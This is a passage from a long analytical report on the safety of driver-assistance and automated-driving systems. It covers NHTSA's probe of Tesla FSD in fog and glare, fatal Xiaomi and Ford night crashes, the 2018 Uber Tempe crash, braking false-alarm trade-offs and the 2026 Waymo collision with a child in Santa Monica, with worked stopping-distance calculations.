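Tesla reported the fatal crash to NHTSA on June 27, 2024, seven months after it happened, and began developing an update to the degradation detection system the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had already had it, though not necessarily prevented them. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had received it. The agency was also concerned that the updated system, like the original, fails to detect poor visibility or warn drivers appropriately.

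Tesla's other public answer is a technique it calls direct photon counting. The company said on an April 2025 earnings call that this eliminates the degradation its cameras suffer in glare. Each pixel in a camera sensor collects electric charge as light hits it, and can hold only a limited amount. Ordinary image processing then compresses the measurements into a picture, which can discard faint differences in very bright or dark areas. If photon counting means the software works from the raw measurements, it could keep some of those differences. It could not recover detail from pixels that direct sunlight had already filled, and it would not stop fog from obscuring the view.

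Most of Tesla's side of the case is secret. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked NHTSA to protect the marked parts of its first response "in perpetuity", arguing that competitors could use them to improve their own technology and "nefarious actors" could use them to smear the brand. A later response has no public version, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025). In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026), Tesla asked in March for the same protection for data about eight incidents. Tesla did not immediately respond when Bloomberg asked for comment on NHTSA's escalation of the probe, according to Transport Topics' *NHTSA Escalates Safety Probe of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving'* (2026).

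### The "Radar Saves Us" document

On July 2, 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests. One concerns "Radar Saves Us", an internal document Tesla had submitted earlier in the investigation. NHTSA describes it as particularly relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of a camera-only system, and demands the related emails, meeting notes, test records and safety assessments (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026).

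Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has defended removing radar by arguing that it made perception worse. In a post quoted in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, he wrote that cameras had become so good that radar "actually reduced SNR". SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, which compares useful information with misleading information. The argument has some merit, because conventional radar can easily mistake a bridge for a stopped car. When the radar indicates an obstacle and the camera doesn't, the software has to choose which sensor to rely on.

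But the argument is weakest in the conditions under investigation. Radar works through fog and dust, and glare does not affect it. Even conventional radar is good at following a moving vehicle, so it might have helped in the crashes where FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead, if that vehicle was moving. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) quotes private messages in which Musk conceded that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", though he added that no such radar existed at the time.

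Electrek also infers that the document "almost certainly" contains Tesla's own analysis of situations that radar catches and cameras miss. The document is not public, so this is a guess based on three words in its title, which don't show what Tesla tested or concluded.

NHTSA has also asked Tesla why, in 2024, it changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A driver looking out of the side window may well miss a silent yellow message. NHTSA also lists 15 public statements by Tesla and Musk, including the claim that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and asks whether each implies more capability than the system has. Judging by the circumstances of the nine crashes, NHTSA thinks drivers may not have known that FSD had reached its limits, or that they had to intervene.

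Tesla's answers were due on August 12. On August 6, NHTSA extended the deadline to September 23 for eight of the 24 requests, including the one about the radar document (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). The extension is the latest step NHTSA is known to have published in the case, and the agency has not announced a conclusion about whether the cars have a defect.

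### How a system can judge its own visibility

In fog, a camera can estimate visibility from how quickly contrast fades with distance. Suppose D₀ is the difference in brightness between a white lane marking and the asphalt beside it, seen from close up. In uniform fog, the difference that reaches a camera s metres away is

D = D₀e^(−βs)

where β measures how thick the fog is. Meteorologists commonly define visibility as the distance at which contrast falls to 5%, which works out at about 3/β. The camera doesn't need to know D₀, because it can compare two identical markings at different distances. If the difference in brightness is 40 units at 20 metres and 16 at 50 metres, then β = ln(40/16)/30, or about 0.03 per metre, and visibility is about 100 metres.

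Even this simple case requires clean markings, fairly even fog and a good estimate of the distance to each marking. Meteorological visibility is also longer than the distance at which many hazards can be seen. A grey car has little contrast in fog, and the software can recognise it only once it is more than barely visible.

Glare has no equivalent formula. It depends on the angle of the sun, dirt on the windscreen and the direction of the road, and it can appear within a second as a car leaves a tunnel or rounds a bend. It may also affect only a small part of the image. If that part contains the lane ahead, the camera can miss a stopped truck even though the image's average contrast is acceptable.

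A system can also check for poor visibility by looking for things the camera should see. If it was tracking a car 60 metres ahead and the car disappears without changing lanes, poor visibility is a likely explanation. A detailed map can help by showing where the camera should find a sign or a lane marking. If the vehicle also has radar, a strong echo with nothing at that position in the image is another clue, but a camera-only car lacks this check.

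Developers can instead train a model on labelled examples to recognise poor images. Tesla seems to do this, since NHTSA asks about the training data and cut-off points of two components, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", including how many of the examples show fog, glare or airborne dust.

All of these methods have to distinguish an empty road from a road the camera can't see. Both can produce a smooth, pale image with no objects in it, so the perception software may report no obstacles for either. Its confidence in the objects it detects can't be used to tell whether it has missed others.

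The cut-off point is also a compromise. Suppose a monitor checks the image once a second and wrongly reports poor visibility in one check out of a thousand. If every error triggers an alert, the driver gets three or four false warnings an hour and will probably learn to ignore them. Requiring several bad checks in a row prevents most of these false warnings but delays real ones by several seconds. In its letter, NHTSA asks Tesla what it changed to reduce false alarms in poor visibility and whether the system missed more real cases as a result. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that on the day NHTSA sent the letter, it closed a separate investigation into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas, citing a low demonstrated hazard.

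### From visibility to a safe speed

Once a system has an estimate of its sight distance, it can calculate a safe speed with the inverse stopping formula. Suppose fog limits sight distance to s = 50 metres, the reaction time is t = 0.5 seconds and the brakes slow the car at a = 7 m/s². Then

v = −(7 × 0.5) + √((7 × 0.5)² + 2 × 7 × 50) = −3.5 + √712.25 ≈ 23.2 m/s

or about 83 km/h on a dry road. On a wet one, with a = 4 m/s², the highest safe speed is about 65 km/h.

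If the car is still travelling at 120 km/h on the dry road, it covers almost 17 metres before the brakes take effect. It then has 33 metres left to brake and hits the obstacle at about 91 km/h. If a visibility monitor only alerts the driver, the car does not slow down until the driver responds.

In a letter, NHTSA has asked Tesla for the numbers needed for such a calculation. The agency requested the maximum distances at which FSD can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. It also asked how long the system takes to recognise an obscured view, alert the driver and switch itself off. If those figures became public, anyone could check whether FSD's speed in fog is consistent with its detection range. Tesla did not ask for more time on either request.

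### Crashes without a mileage

The count of nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles is a poor measure of how dangerous FSD is in fog. To calculate a crash rate, NHTSA would need to know how many miles the cars drove with FSD on in poor visibility. In the July letter, NHTSA asks for mileage by month and driving mode but not by weather or light, so even a complete answer would not provide the rate. A fair comparison would also require the crash rate for human drivers in the same glare and fog. No one outside Tesla knows how often the system warned in time and the driver took over.

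The count is probably too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying all relevant crashes, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), part of a separate inquiry, describes numerous crash reports that Tesla submitted several months or more after the crashes.

A letter from two Democratic senators, published by Senator Markey's office (2026), adds that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that transmits data to Tesla. The senators also say that Tesla's safety statistics count a crash only if FSD was on within the five seconds before it, while the federal reporting rule uses 30 seconds. If a driver spots a problem late, switches FSD off and crashes six seconds later, the crash would be missing from Tesla's figures. The letter is advocacy and takes much of its evidence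 from a Reuters investigation, but the difference between the two time limits matters particularly in handover crashes.

Redactions make it harder to learn from the crashes that Tesla does report. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) describes three more fatal US crashes, using redacted federal records. Autopilot is Tesla's older driver assistance system. These crashes may not have involved poor visibility, and they cannot simply be added to the nine.

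### Stationary obstacles at night: Xiaomi and Ford

The Tesla investigation largely excludes ordinary darkness, because NHTSA defines reduced visibility as conditions the vehicle cannot clear, and notes that headlights may clear darkness and wipers may clear rain. But headlights have limited range, and driver assistance systems from Xiaomi and Ford have been involved in fatal night-time crashes with stationary obstacles at highway speed.

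The first crash happened on March 29, 2025, on an expressway in the Chinese province of Anhui. Roadworks had closed the lane ahead and diverted traffic to the opposite carriageway. A Xiaomi SU7, a standard version without lidar, was driving at 116 km/h with its driver assistance on. It hit a concrete barrier, and three people died. Three days later, Xiaomi published a timeline from the car's data.

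| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:27:17 | Driver assistance switches on, at 116 km/h |
| 22:28:17 | Mild distraction alert |
| 22:36:48 | Alert that the driver's hands are off the wheel |
| 22:44:24 | Warning of an obstacle ahead; the car begins to slow |
| 22:44:25 | Driver takes over, steers left and presses the brake pedal to 31% |
| 22:44:26 | Driver steers slightly right, with the brake pedal at 38% |
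| 22:44:26–22:44:28 | Car hits the concrete barrier |

The last speed Xiaomi could confirm before the impact was about 97 km/h. According to the timeline, the collision came roughly two to four seconds after the warning. At the average of 97 and 116 km/h, the car would have covered about 60 to 120 metres in that time. With the dry-road values above, a full emergency stop from 116 km/h takes about 90 metres. The timestamps are rounded to whole seconds, which is too coarse to show whether automatic full braking would have prevented the collision, but it would almost certainly have reduced the impact speed.

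Xiaomi said the car's automatic emergency braking did not respond to obstacles such as traffic cones, water-filled barriers, rocks and animals. The driver assistance system detected an obstacle, but it slowed the car only briefly before the driver took over. These details come from Xiaomi and don't show when the driver first saw the roadworks.

In the two American cases, the system did not brake for the obstacle. On February 24, 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free driver assistance, hit a Honda CR-V stopped in a lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio and killed the Honda's driver. On March 3, another Mach-E using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia and killed two people. Both crashes happened at night and were investigated by the NTSB.

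NHTSA opened its own defect investigation and upgraded it in January 2025. It found that BlueCruise's cruise control ignores reported stationary objects when the car is travelling at 62 mph (100 km/h) or more. Ford designed it this way to avoid false alarms from distant objects. NHTSA also noted that the system may perform less well in poor light.

The Mach-E has both radar and cameras, unlike a Tesla, but a second type of sensor does not help much if the software discards what it detects. At 62 mph, the car needs about 69 metres to stop, assuming a half-second reaction. A driver who hasn't noticed a stationary car by that distance can't rely on BlueCruise to avoid it. A camera inside the car checks whether the driver is facing the road, but a driver can look straight ahead and still miss an unlit vehicle.

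### How long a human takes to take over

Takeover time is the time from the automation's warning until the driver first brakes, steers or otherwise takes control. Researchers have measured it mostly in driving simulators. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues combined 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019) and found an average of about 2.7 seconds. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton tested 26 drivers under no time pressure and recorded times from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. Drivers took longer if they had been reading.

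The second study is better evidence of how long people take when they have a choice than of how quickly they respond in an emergency. But even the average of 2.7 seconds may be too short for a driver in sudden glare, who has to work out what the system has missed as well as find the pedals. Touching the wheel or brake also only starts the response. In the Xiaomi timeline, the driver took over within about a second or two of the warning, considerably faster than average, but initially pressed the brake pedal less than a third of the way.

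The table shows how the delay changes the example with 50 metres of sight distance. All three rows assume braking at 7 m/s².

| Who responds | Delay before braking | Highest safe speed with 50 m of sight distance | Stopping distance from 120 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system | 0.5 s | 83 km/h | 96 m |
| An attentive driver | 1.5 s | 65 km/h | 129 m |
| A driver taking over after a warning | 2.7 s | 49 km/h | 169 m |

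The last row applies only if the warning comes as soon as the obstacle is within sight distance. If the system needs another second to detect that its view is poor, a car at 120 km/h travels a further 33 metres. An alert "immediately before the crash", as in the Tesla cases, leaves an average driver no time to respond.

A system can recover some of this distance by slowing the car while it waits for the driver. If it brakes gently at 2 m/s² during the 2.7 seconds, the speed drops from 120 to about 101 km/h before the driver brakes hard, and the total stopping distance falls from 169 metres to 138. Gentle braking is also less dangerous than an emergency stop if the warning is false. NHTSA has asked Tesla whether FSD slows, brakes or steers before it hands over in poor visibility, and how long after the alert it switches off.

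## An object seen but not understood: the Tempe crash of 2018

A vehicle can detect an object in time to stop and still hit it if the software misjudges where the object is going. On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, detected Elaine Herzberg from 107 metres away as she pushed a bicycle across the road. That was more than twice the distance it needed to stop. The vehicle never braked for her and hit her at 39 mph, killing her.

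The vehicle was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system. Because the system was a prototype, an employee sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if necessary. The software is long out of date, but the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) contains an unusually complete record of what the system perceived.

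### The last 5.6 seconds

Streetlights lit the dry road, and the system reported no sensor faults. The car was in the right-hand lane, and Herzberg was crossing from the left where there was no crosswalk. The NTSB gives the distances at 5.6 and 3.9 seconds, and the other distances are estimates from the recorded speeds.

| Time before impact | Speed | Distance | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
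| 5.6 s | 44.3 mph | 107 m | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | 44.6 mph | 99 m | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | 44.8 mph | 80 m | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 s | 44.8 mph | 74 m | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8–2.7 s | 44.7 mph | 72–52 m | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 s | 44.6 mph | 50 m | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 s | 44.6 mph | 48 m | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
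| 1.5 s | 43.8 mph | 28 m | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 s | 43.2 mph | 22 m | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |
| 0.2 s | 40.5 mph | 4 m | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the planner prepared to steer around her to the right. By 1.2 seconds there was no longer room, and the software recognised an emergency, but it was designed to hold off braking for one second. At 0.2 seconds, it sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it. The car had slowed slightly before impact because it was due to turn right at the next junction.

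### Why the software did not predict her path

Uber's software predicted an object's path from its past positions and a goal based on its classification. Whenever the software reclassified the pedestrian, it stopped using her past positions and treated her as a new object.

Estimating a pedestrian's speed accurately requires position measurements spread over time. If each measurement is off by about 20 centimetres, two taken a tenth of a second apart give a speed with a typical error of √2 × 0.2 / 0.1, or 2.8 metres per second, which is about twice walking pace. If they are two seconds apart, the error falls to 0.14 metres per second. The software had tracked Herzberg for long enough to determine that she was walking steadily towards the car's lane, but it kept discarding the earlier measurements.

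The goals that the software assigned to objects made its predictions worse. It expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to follow that lane, so even when a label lasted long enough to produce a path, the path ran alongside the car's. It assigned no goal to objects labeled "other" and assumed they would stay where they were.

A correct label might not have helped much either. The software did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing unless they were near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could predict a crossing only from their observed movement, and only while it kept classifying them as pedestrians. Yet Uber trained its operators to expect people to cross between junctions, and its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

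### Would an early response have been enough?

At first detection the car was travelling at 19.8 m/s. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s², so with a half-second reaction time the stopping distance is

d = 19.8 × 0.5 + 19.8² / (2 × 7) ≈ 38 m

The software also let braking increase by only 5 m/s² each second, so full braking took 1.4 seconds to reach. That increases the stopping distance to about 51 metres, still less than half of the 107 metres available. Even with these limits, the system could have started braking as late as about 2.6 seconds before impact, when it first classified her as a bicycle, and still have stopped more or less in time.

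At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car had about 22 metres left and needed 27 to stop at 7 m/s², even with no reaction time. But police tests showed that the car could brake at 0.92 g, or about 9 m/s², which would have stopped it in 21 metres if full braking had begun instantly.

Removing only the one-second delay, the best-known flaw in the design, would have made little difference. If the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, with the limit on how quickly braking could build up still in place, the impact speed would have fallen only from 39 mph to about 35. The car had already covered most of the distance available for braking in the preceding 4.4 seconds, while the software tracked Herzberg without predicting that she would cross.

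The car did not have to stop completely, because she was moving out of its way. Volvo simulated how the car's factory-fitted automatic emergency braking would have responded in 20 variations of her movement. In the simulations, braking began 1.4 seconds before impact, avoided the collision in 17 cases and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed ideal sensors, but in track tests with a dummy pushing a bicycle, the British organisation Thatcham Research also found that the standard car avoided the collision or slowed considerably. Uber had switched this braking off during automated driving because the radars of the Volvo and Uber systems could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise one system's commands over the other's.

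### The operator and the company

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone, which was streaming a television show, distracted her throughout the trip. She looked down about 6 seconds before impact and looked up with 1 second left. The investigators said an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond.

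The NTSB also blamed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its poor oversight of operators and its failure to deal with automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a system that rarely fails. It attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. Uber had no dedicated safety manager, rarely checked the videos of its operators, and had cut the crew from two people to one about five months before the crash. The NTSB also listed as contributing factors Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

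The operator and the software were supposed to compensate for each other's mistakes. But the software gave no alert when the one-second delay began, and even an alert would have left the operator only one second to respond, when the average takeover time is 2.7 seconds. So the delay could help only if the operator had already noticed the hazard.

After the crash, Uber made the software keep an object's history when its label changed and allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It removed the delay, allowed braking to build up four times as fast, and let the system brake even when braking could only soften a collision. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software recognised a pedestrian at 88 metres and braked in time. Uber reported no increase in false alarms. By then, however, it was testing at no more than 25 mph, a speed at which a car can usually wait until an object is close before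 deciding.

### Base rates and false alarms

Uber had added the delay to prevent false alarms, which are a problem for any system that brakes by itself. Lowering the threshold for reacting causes more of them, and because real hazards are rare, even a small error rate can produce more false alarms than real ones.

Suppose a vehicle assesses 100,000 objects, 100 of them hazards. The detection rates below are invented for illustration, but they account for distant objects providing fewer pixels and laser points.

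| Distance and threshold | Hazards caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 99 | 100 | 50% |
| 200 m, low threshold | 90 | 2,000 | 4% |
| 200 m, high threshold | 50 | 100 | 33% |

At 200 metres, the vehicle either brakes for thousands of harmless objects or misses half of the hazards. It can do better by waiting for more evidence, if it has room. Based on the earlier stopping distances for a dry motorway, a car at 120 km/h that detects something at 200 metres can wait about 3 seconds before it has to brake. A loaded truck at 105 km/h can wait less than 2 seconds. One benefit of long-range sensors is therefore extra time to check whether an object is a hazard.

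Current designs wait much less before braking than Uber's did. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Pan, Nenchev and colleagues, 2026) describes a backup system that normally requires two or three consecutive lidar scans, at ten scans per second, before it brakes. It can act on an object's position alone, before it has a reliable estimate of the object's speed. In simulations of a small object crossing in front of a car at up to 30 km/h, it braked in 76% of the avoidable collisions and in 1.12% of the harmless crossings. If one real crossing in a thousand would lead to an avoidable collision, the system would make about 15 needless stops for every justified one at those rates.

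Waiting can remove many false alarms. *LSRE* (2025) used 30 minutes of uneventful simulated driving to test a model that looks for risky situations. The model wrongly reported danger in 8.29% of frames. A filter that smooths its output over time reduced this to 0.98%, which is still about 18 seconds of false warnings in half an hour. False-alarm rates low enough to be acceptable on the road are also hard to measure. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) notes that 50 minutes of test driving cannot show whether a system produces one false alarm per hour.

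### Unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas

Tesla's driver assistance had the opposite problem. In February 2022, NHTSA began investigating complaints that 2021 and 2022 Model 3 and Model Y cars braked for no apparent reason. The agency's closing document, *Unexpected Brake Activation*, is dated June 29, 2026.

Cars typically lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking. After removing duplicates, NHTSA counted about 25,900 incidents but no collisions. Some of Tesla's data matched the timing of its switch to cameras alone. Tesla released software updates in early 2022, and reports to NHTSA fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026.

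NHTSA judged the hazard low because the cars stayed in their lanes and the gap to the vehicle behind did not shrink enough to cause a collision. A simple calculation supports this. If the driver behind brakes equally hard but 1.5 seconds later, the gap shrinks by the speed lost multiplied by 1.5 seconds. A loss of 20 mph shrinks it by 13 metres, and a car following one second behind at 70 mph has a gap of 31 metres. A false emergency stop from 70 mph would require 47 metres, more than that gap. The agency adds that closing the case is not a finding that no defect exists.

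Other false alarms have hurt people. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) found that hard braking by Zoox's automated driving system contributed to four collisions, three of them with injuries. According to the recall notice from NHTSA (2025), the vehicles could brake hard when a motorcyclist approached quickly from behind or a cyclist entered a nearby crosswalk. Zoox's software sometimes predicted collisions that were not going to happen, the opposite of the Uber software's error in Tempe. In an investigation of Honda's automatic emergency braking, a driver-assistance feature, NHTSA had counted 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents by April 2024 that may be related to needless braking.

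The right threshold therefore depends on how much harm each error does. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) calculates this from recorded drives. In one drive, the software tracked a non-existent object about 20 metres ahead for 19 seconds, which could have made the car slow by about 26 km/h unnecessarily. In another, it missed a real vehicle in the car's lane for 16 seconds, but avoiding it would have required braking at only 2.4 m/s². Between 65 and 93% of the errors fell below the researchers' thresholds for a critical error, but a simple count of missed and false objects would give them the same weight as critical ones.

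### Tracking and prediction since 2018

Newer systems depend less on a single label. Waymo's model accompanies its list of objects with learned numbers based on sensor data collected over time, which can preserve evidence of movement even when the label is wrong. Waymo does not say how often its software loses track of an object or relabels it.

Unfamiliar objects are still much harder to track than familiar ones. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *NOVA* that the labels given to such objects tend to change from frame to frame, as happened in Tempe. Their tracker uses a small language model to decide whether a new detection continues an existing track. In training, they replace the names of unfamiliar types of object with "Unknown" so that the model learns to rely on position, size and movement. On a standard set of city recordings, the tracker scored 49% for familiar types and 22% for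 unfamiliar ones, for which an earlier method scored 2%.

Many trackers use a Kalman filter, which predicts an object's next position and then corrects the prediction with the new measurement, giving more weight to whichever is less uncertain. Osterburg, Schütte and Bertram (2026) found in *CANMOT* that standard versions severely underestimate their uncertainty. An overconfident tracker can give the planner a precise but wrong path, and nothing then triggers the planner to slow the car. They improved tracking by using separate uncertainty settings for each type of object. But this makes the motion estimate depend on the label again, so a person pushing a bicycle could get the settings for a vehicle.

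## A child hidden behind a parked car: the Santa Monica collision of 2026

On the morning of January 23, 2026, a driverless Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. She had probably been in view for about one second, whereas the software in the Tempe crash had tracked the pedestrian for more than five seconds before the car hit her. Hardly anyone disputes that the Waymo braked hard once the girl appeared, but people disagree about how fast it should have been going before she came into view.

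### The street at drop-off time

The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the fullest account, though its findings are preliminary. At about 8:30 am, the Waymo dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school on Pearl Street. Now empty, it turned left onto 24th Street and headed north. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane for the stop sign at Pearl Street.

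The girl got out of the right rear door of the fifth vehicle, on the side away from the Waymo. She moved towards the front of that vehicle and crossed "at a rapid pace" through the gap behind the fourth, a Chevrolet Suburban. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph on a dry road in daylight. It braked but hit her near its front right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb and did not need an ambulance.

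NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) gives a different account, in which the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, with several other double-parked vehicles, other children and a crossing guard nearby. The NTSB's version came five weeks later and draws on video from the school and the car, so its description of a queue is probably more accurate. Either way, the tall vehicle blocked the view. Santa Monica police said the girl crossed away from the crosswalk and the crossing guard, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*.

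The impact speed comes only from Waymo. Its *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) gives it as "under 6 mph", and its crash report to NHTSA, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), lists 6 mph. The NTSB has confirmed the 17 mph figure but has not published an impact speed.

It is unclear from the published figures whether the car was speeding. College Towns' *Waymo Hits a Kid Walking to School*, an account of a visit to the site, states that the Waymo was doing 17 mph in a 15 mph zone. But the NTSB places the collision about 40 feet (12 metres) beyond the end of that zone, where the limit was 25 mph. If the car braked at 7 m/s² after a delay of 0.15 to 0.5 seconds, it was 5 to 7 metres from the point of impact when the girl appeared. By then it had been out of the 15 mph zone for 0.6 to 1 second. Accelerating from 15 to 17 mph normally takes less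 than half a second, so the car could have obeyed both limits, but it could also have been doing 17 mph inside the zone.

### Two open investigations

The NTSB is still determining the probable cause and intends to issue recommendations. NHTSA opened its own investigation on January 28, covering an estimated 3,067 vehicles. It is asking whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the young pedestrians nearby. It also plans to examine how Waymo's system is meant to behave in and around school zones, whether it obeys posted speed limits there, and what the car did after the impact. The NTSB reports that the car stopped almost immediately, and that a Waymo remote assistance agent in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb.

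Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report from November 9, mentions the Santa Monica investigation but reports no outcome. It mainly covers a separate NHTSA inquiry into whether a software recall stopped Waymo's cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. A stopped school bus is in plain view, so those cases concern the rules the software follows near children and have little to do with detection.

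### How Waymo's attentive human works

Waymo argues that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. The company attributes this figure to its "peer-reviewed model" and links to its *Benchmarking AV safety* (2022). Because impact energy grows with the square of speed, a car at 14 mph hits with more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph.

Waymo calls the model NIEON, for a driver who is non-impaired with eyes always on the conflict. Its first part predicts when the driver reacts. Engström, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling road user response timing in naturalistic traffic conflicts*, treat a reaction as the result of surprise. The driver expects, for example, that the lane ahead will stay clear, and evidence against that expectation builds up until the driver acts. Human annotators mark when the surprising evidence begins and when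 it is complete, and the time between the two is the ramp-up time. The researchers fitted a straight line relating response time to ramp-up time in real crashes and near-crashes where drivers had their eyes on the road. The shorter the ramp-up, the faster the predicted response, so the model predicts a quicker reaction to a child who darts out than to a car that drifts slowly across a lane marking.

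The second part sets how hard the driver brakes. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues model braking that builds up by 30 m/s² each second to a maximum of 8.3 m/s². They also simulate swerves to the left and right, excluding any that leave the road or hit fixed objects.

These values show roughly how small the difference between the two drivers is. The model human, which hits the girl at 14 mph, has to start braking about 2.1 metres before the point of impact. A car that brakes the same way but slows to 6 mph has to start about 4.1 metres before it. At 17 mph, a car covers the two-metre difference in a quarter of a second.

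A quarter of a second is a believable advantage for a computer over a person. Scanlon and colleagues, who all worked for Waymo, compared the company's system with a model human driver in simulations of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. In 16 conflicts that someone else had started, Waymo's system prevented 12 collisions and the model human prevented 10. The system reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, compared with 84% for the model human. The benchmark is also demanding in one respect, because real drivers look away, and the researchers write that no such perfectly consistent driver exists. Developers can make it more or less demanding by shifting the response-time line, which according to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) is much like choosing a different percentile of human drivers.

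Reviewers assessed the method years before the crash, so they never saw the calculation that produced the 14 mph figure. Outsiders can't repeat it because Waymo's post does not give the girl's speed, the distance at which she became visible or either driver's reaction time.

### Why the model can't settle the question of caution

The model human starts with the speed and lane position the Waymo had when the conflict began, as Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge. They separate collision avoidance, the emergency braking or steering once a conflict exists, from conflict avoidance, which includes keeping to the speed limit and "managing occlusions". The model tests only collision avoidance, and its starting conditions already include the benefit of the Waymo's conflict avoidance.

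Waymo's comparison has the modelled attentive driver pass the school queue at 17 mph because its own car did. If the car had approached at 25 mph, the modelled driver would have too, and Waymo could still have reported that its system braked sooner. NHTSA is asking about the approach, which the comparison makes identical for both drivers by design.

Waymo's own simulations suggest that how a car approaches a hazard matters a great deal. In an earlier study of the same Arizona crashes, its system avoided 32 of the 39 collisions (82%) in which it had to respond to someone else. Only 12 of those 32 needed an emergency manoeuvre. The system avoided the other 20 or so because of how it was already driving.

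Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in self-driving vehicle safety, argues in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that a crash can be physically unavoidable at the last moment even though a careful, competent driver would never have come close to it. He told Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) that such a driver would have adjusted to the chaos of drop-off time or taken another street. He also pointed out that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records. In the same article, Missy Cummings, a former senior safety adviser at NHTSA, called on Waymo to release the video.

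Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, takes a more favourable view in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. He said that Waymo's cars keep to speed limits, unlike many people in school zones, and that a faster car would have done much more harm. That is a fair point about typical drivers, but Koopman is describing a careful driver, and "human driver" can mean either. Comparing the Waymo with typical drivers would require measuring how fast they pass that queue on a school morning.

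### One mile per hour slower

Under constant braking, the difference between the squares of the starting and final speeds depends only on how hard the car brakes and over what distance. For the Waymo, that difference was 17² − 6² = 253, in mph squared. A car that braked equally hard over the same distance would have stopped just in time from

√(17² − 6²) = √253 ≈ 15.9 mph

The same calculation works for the model human, whose difference is 17² − 14² = 93.

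| Approach speed | Impact speed with the Waymo's braking distance | Impact speed with the model human's braking distance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | Stops | 3 mph |
| 15 mph | Stops | 11 mph |
| 17 mph | 6 mph | 14 mph |
| 20 mph | 12 mph | 18 mph |
| 25 mph | 19 mph | 23 mph |

The table supports both sides. At any given approach speed, the quicker response helps considerably. But a human driving past at 10 mph would have done better than the Waymo did at 17 mph, even with the slower reaction. At 25 mph, the posted limit at the site, the Waymo would still have hit the child at 19 mph despite its quick response.

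The calculation assumes constant braking and ignores the delay before the brakes take effect. A slower car travels less far during that delay, so with a half-second delay and braking at 7 m/s², the threshold rises to about 16.3 mph. If "under 6 mph" means 5 mph, the threshold would be slightly higher. The car might not have needed to stop at all, since the girl came from its left and had almost cleared its right side.

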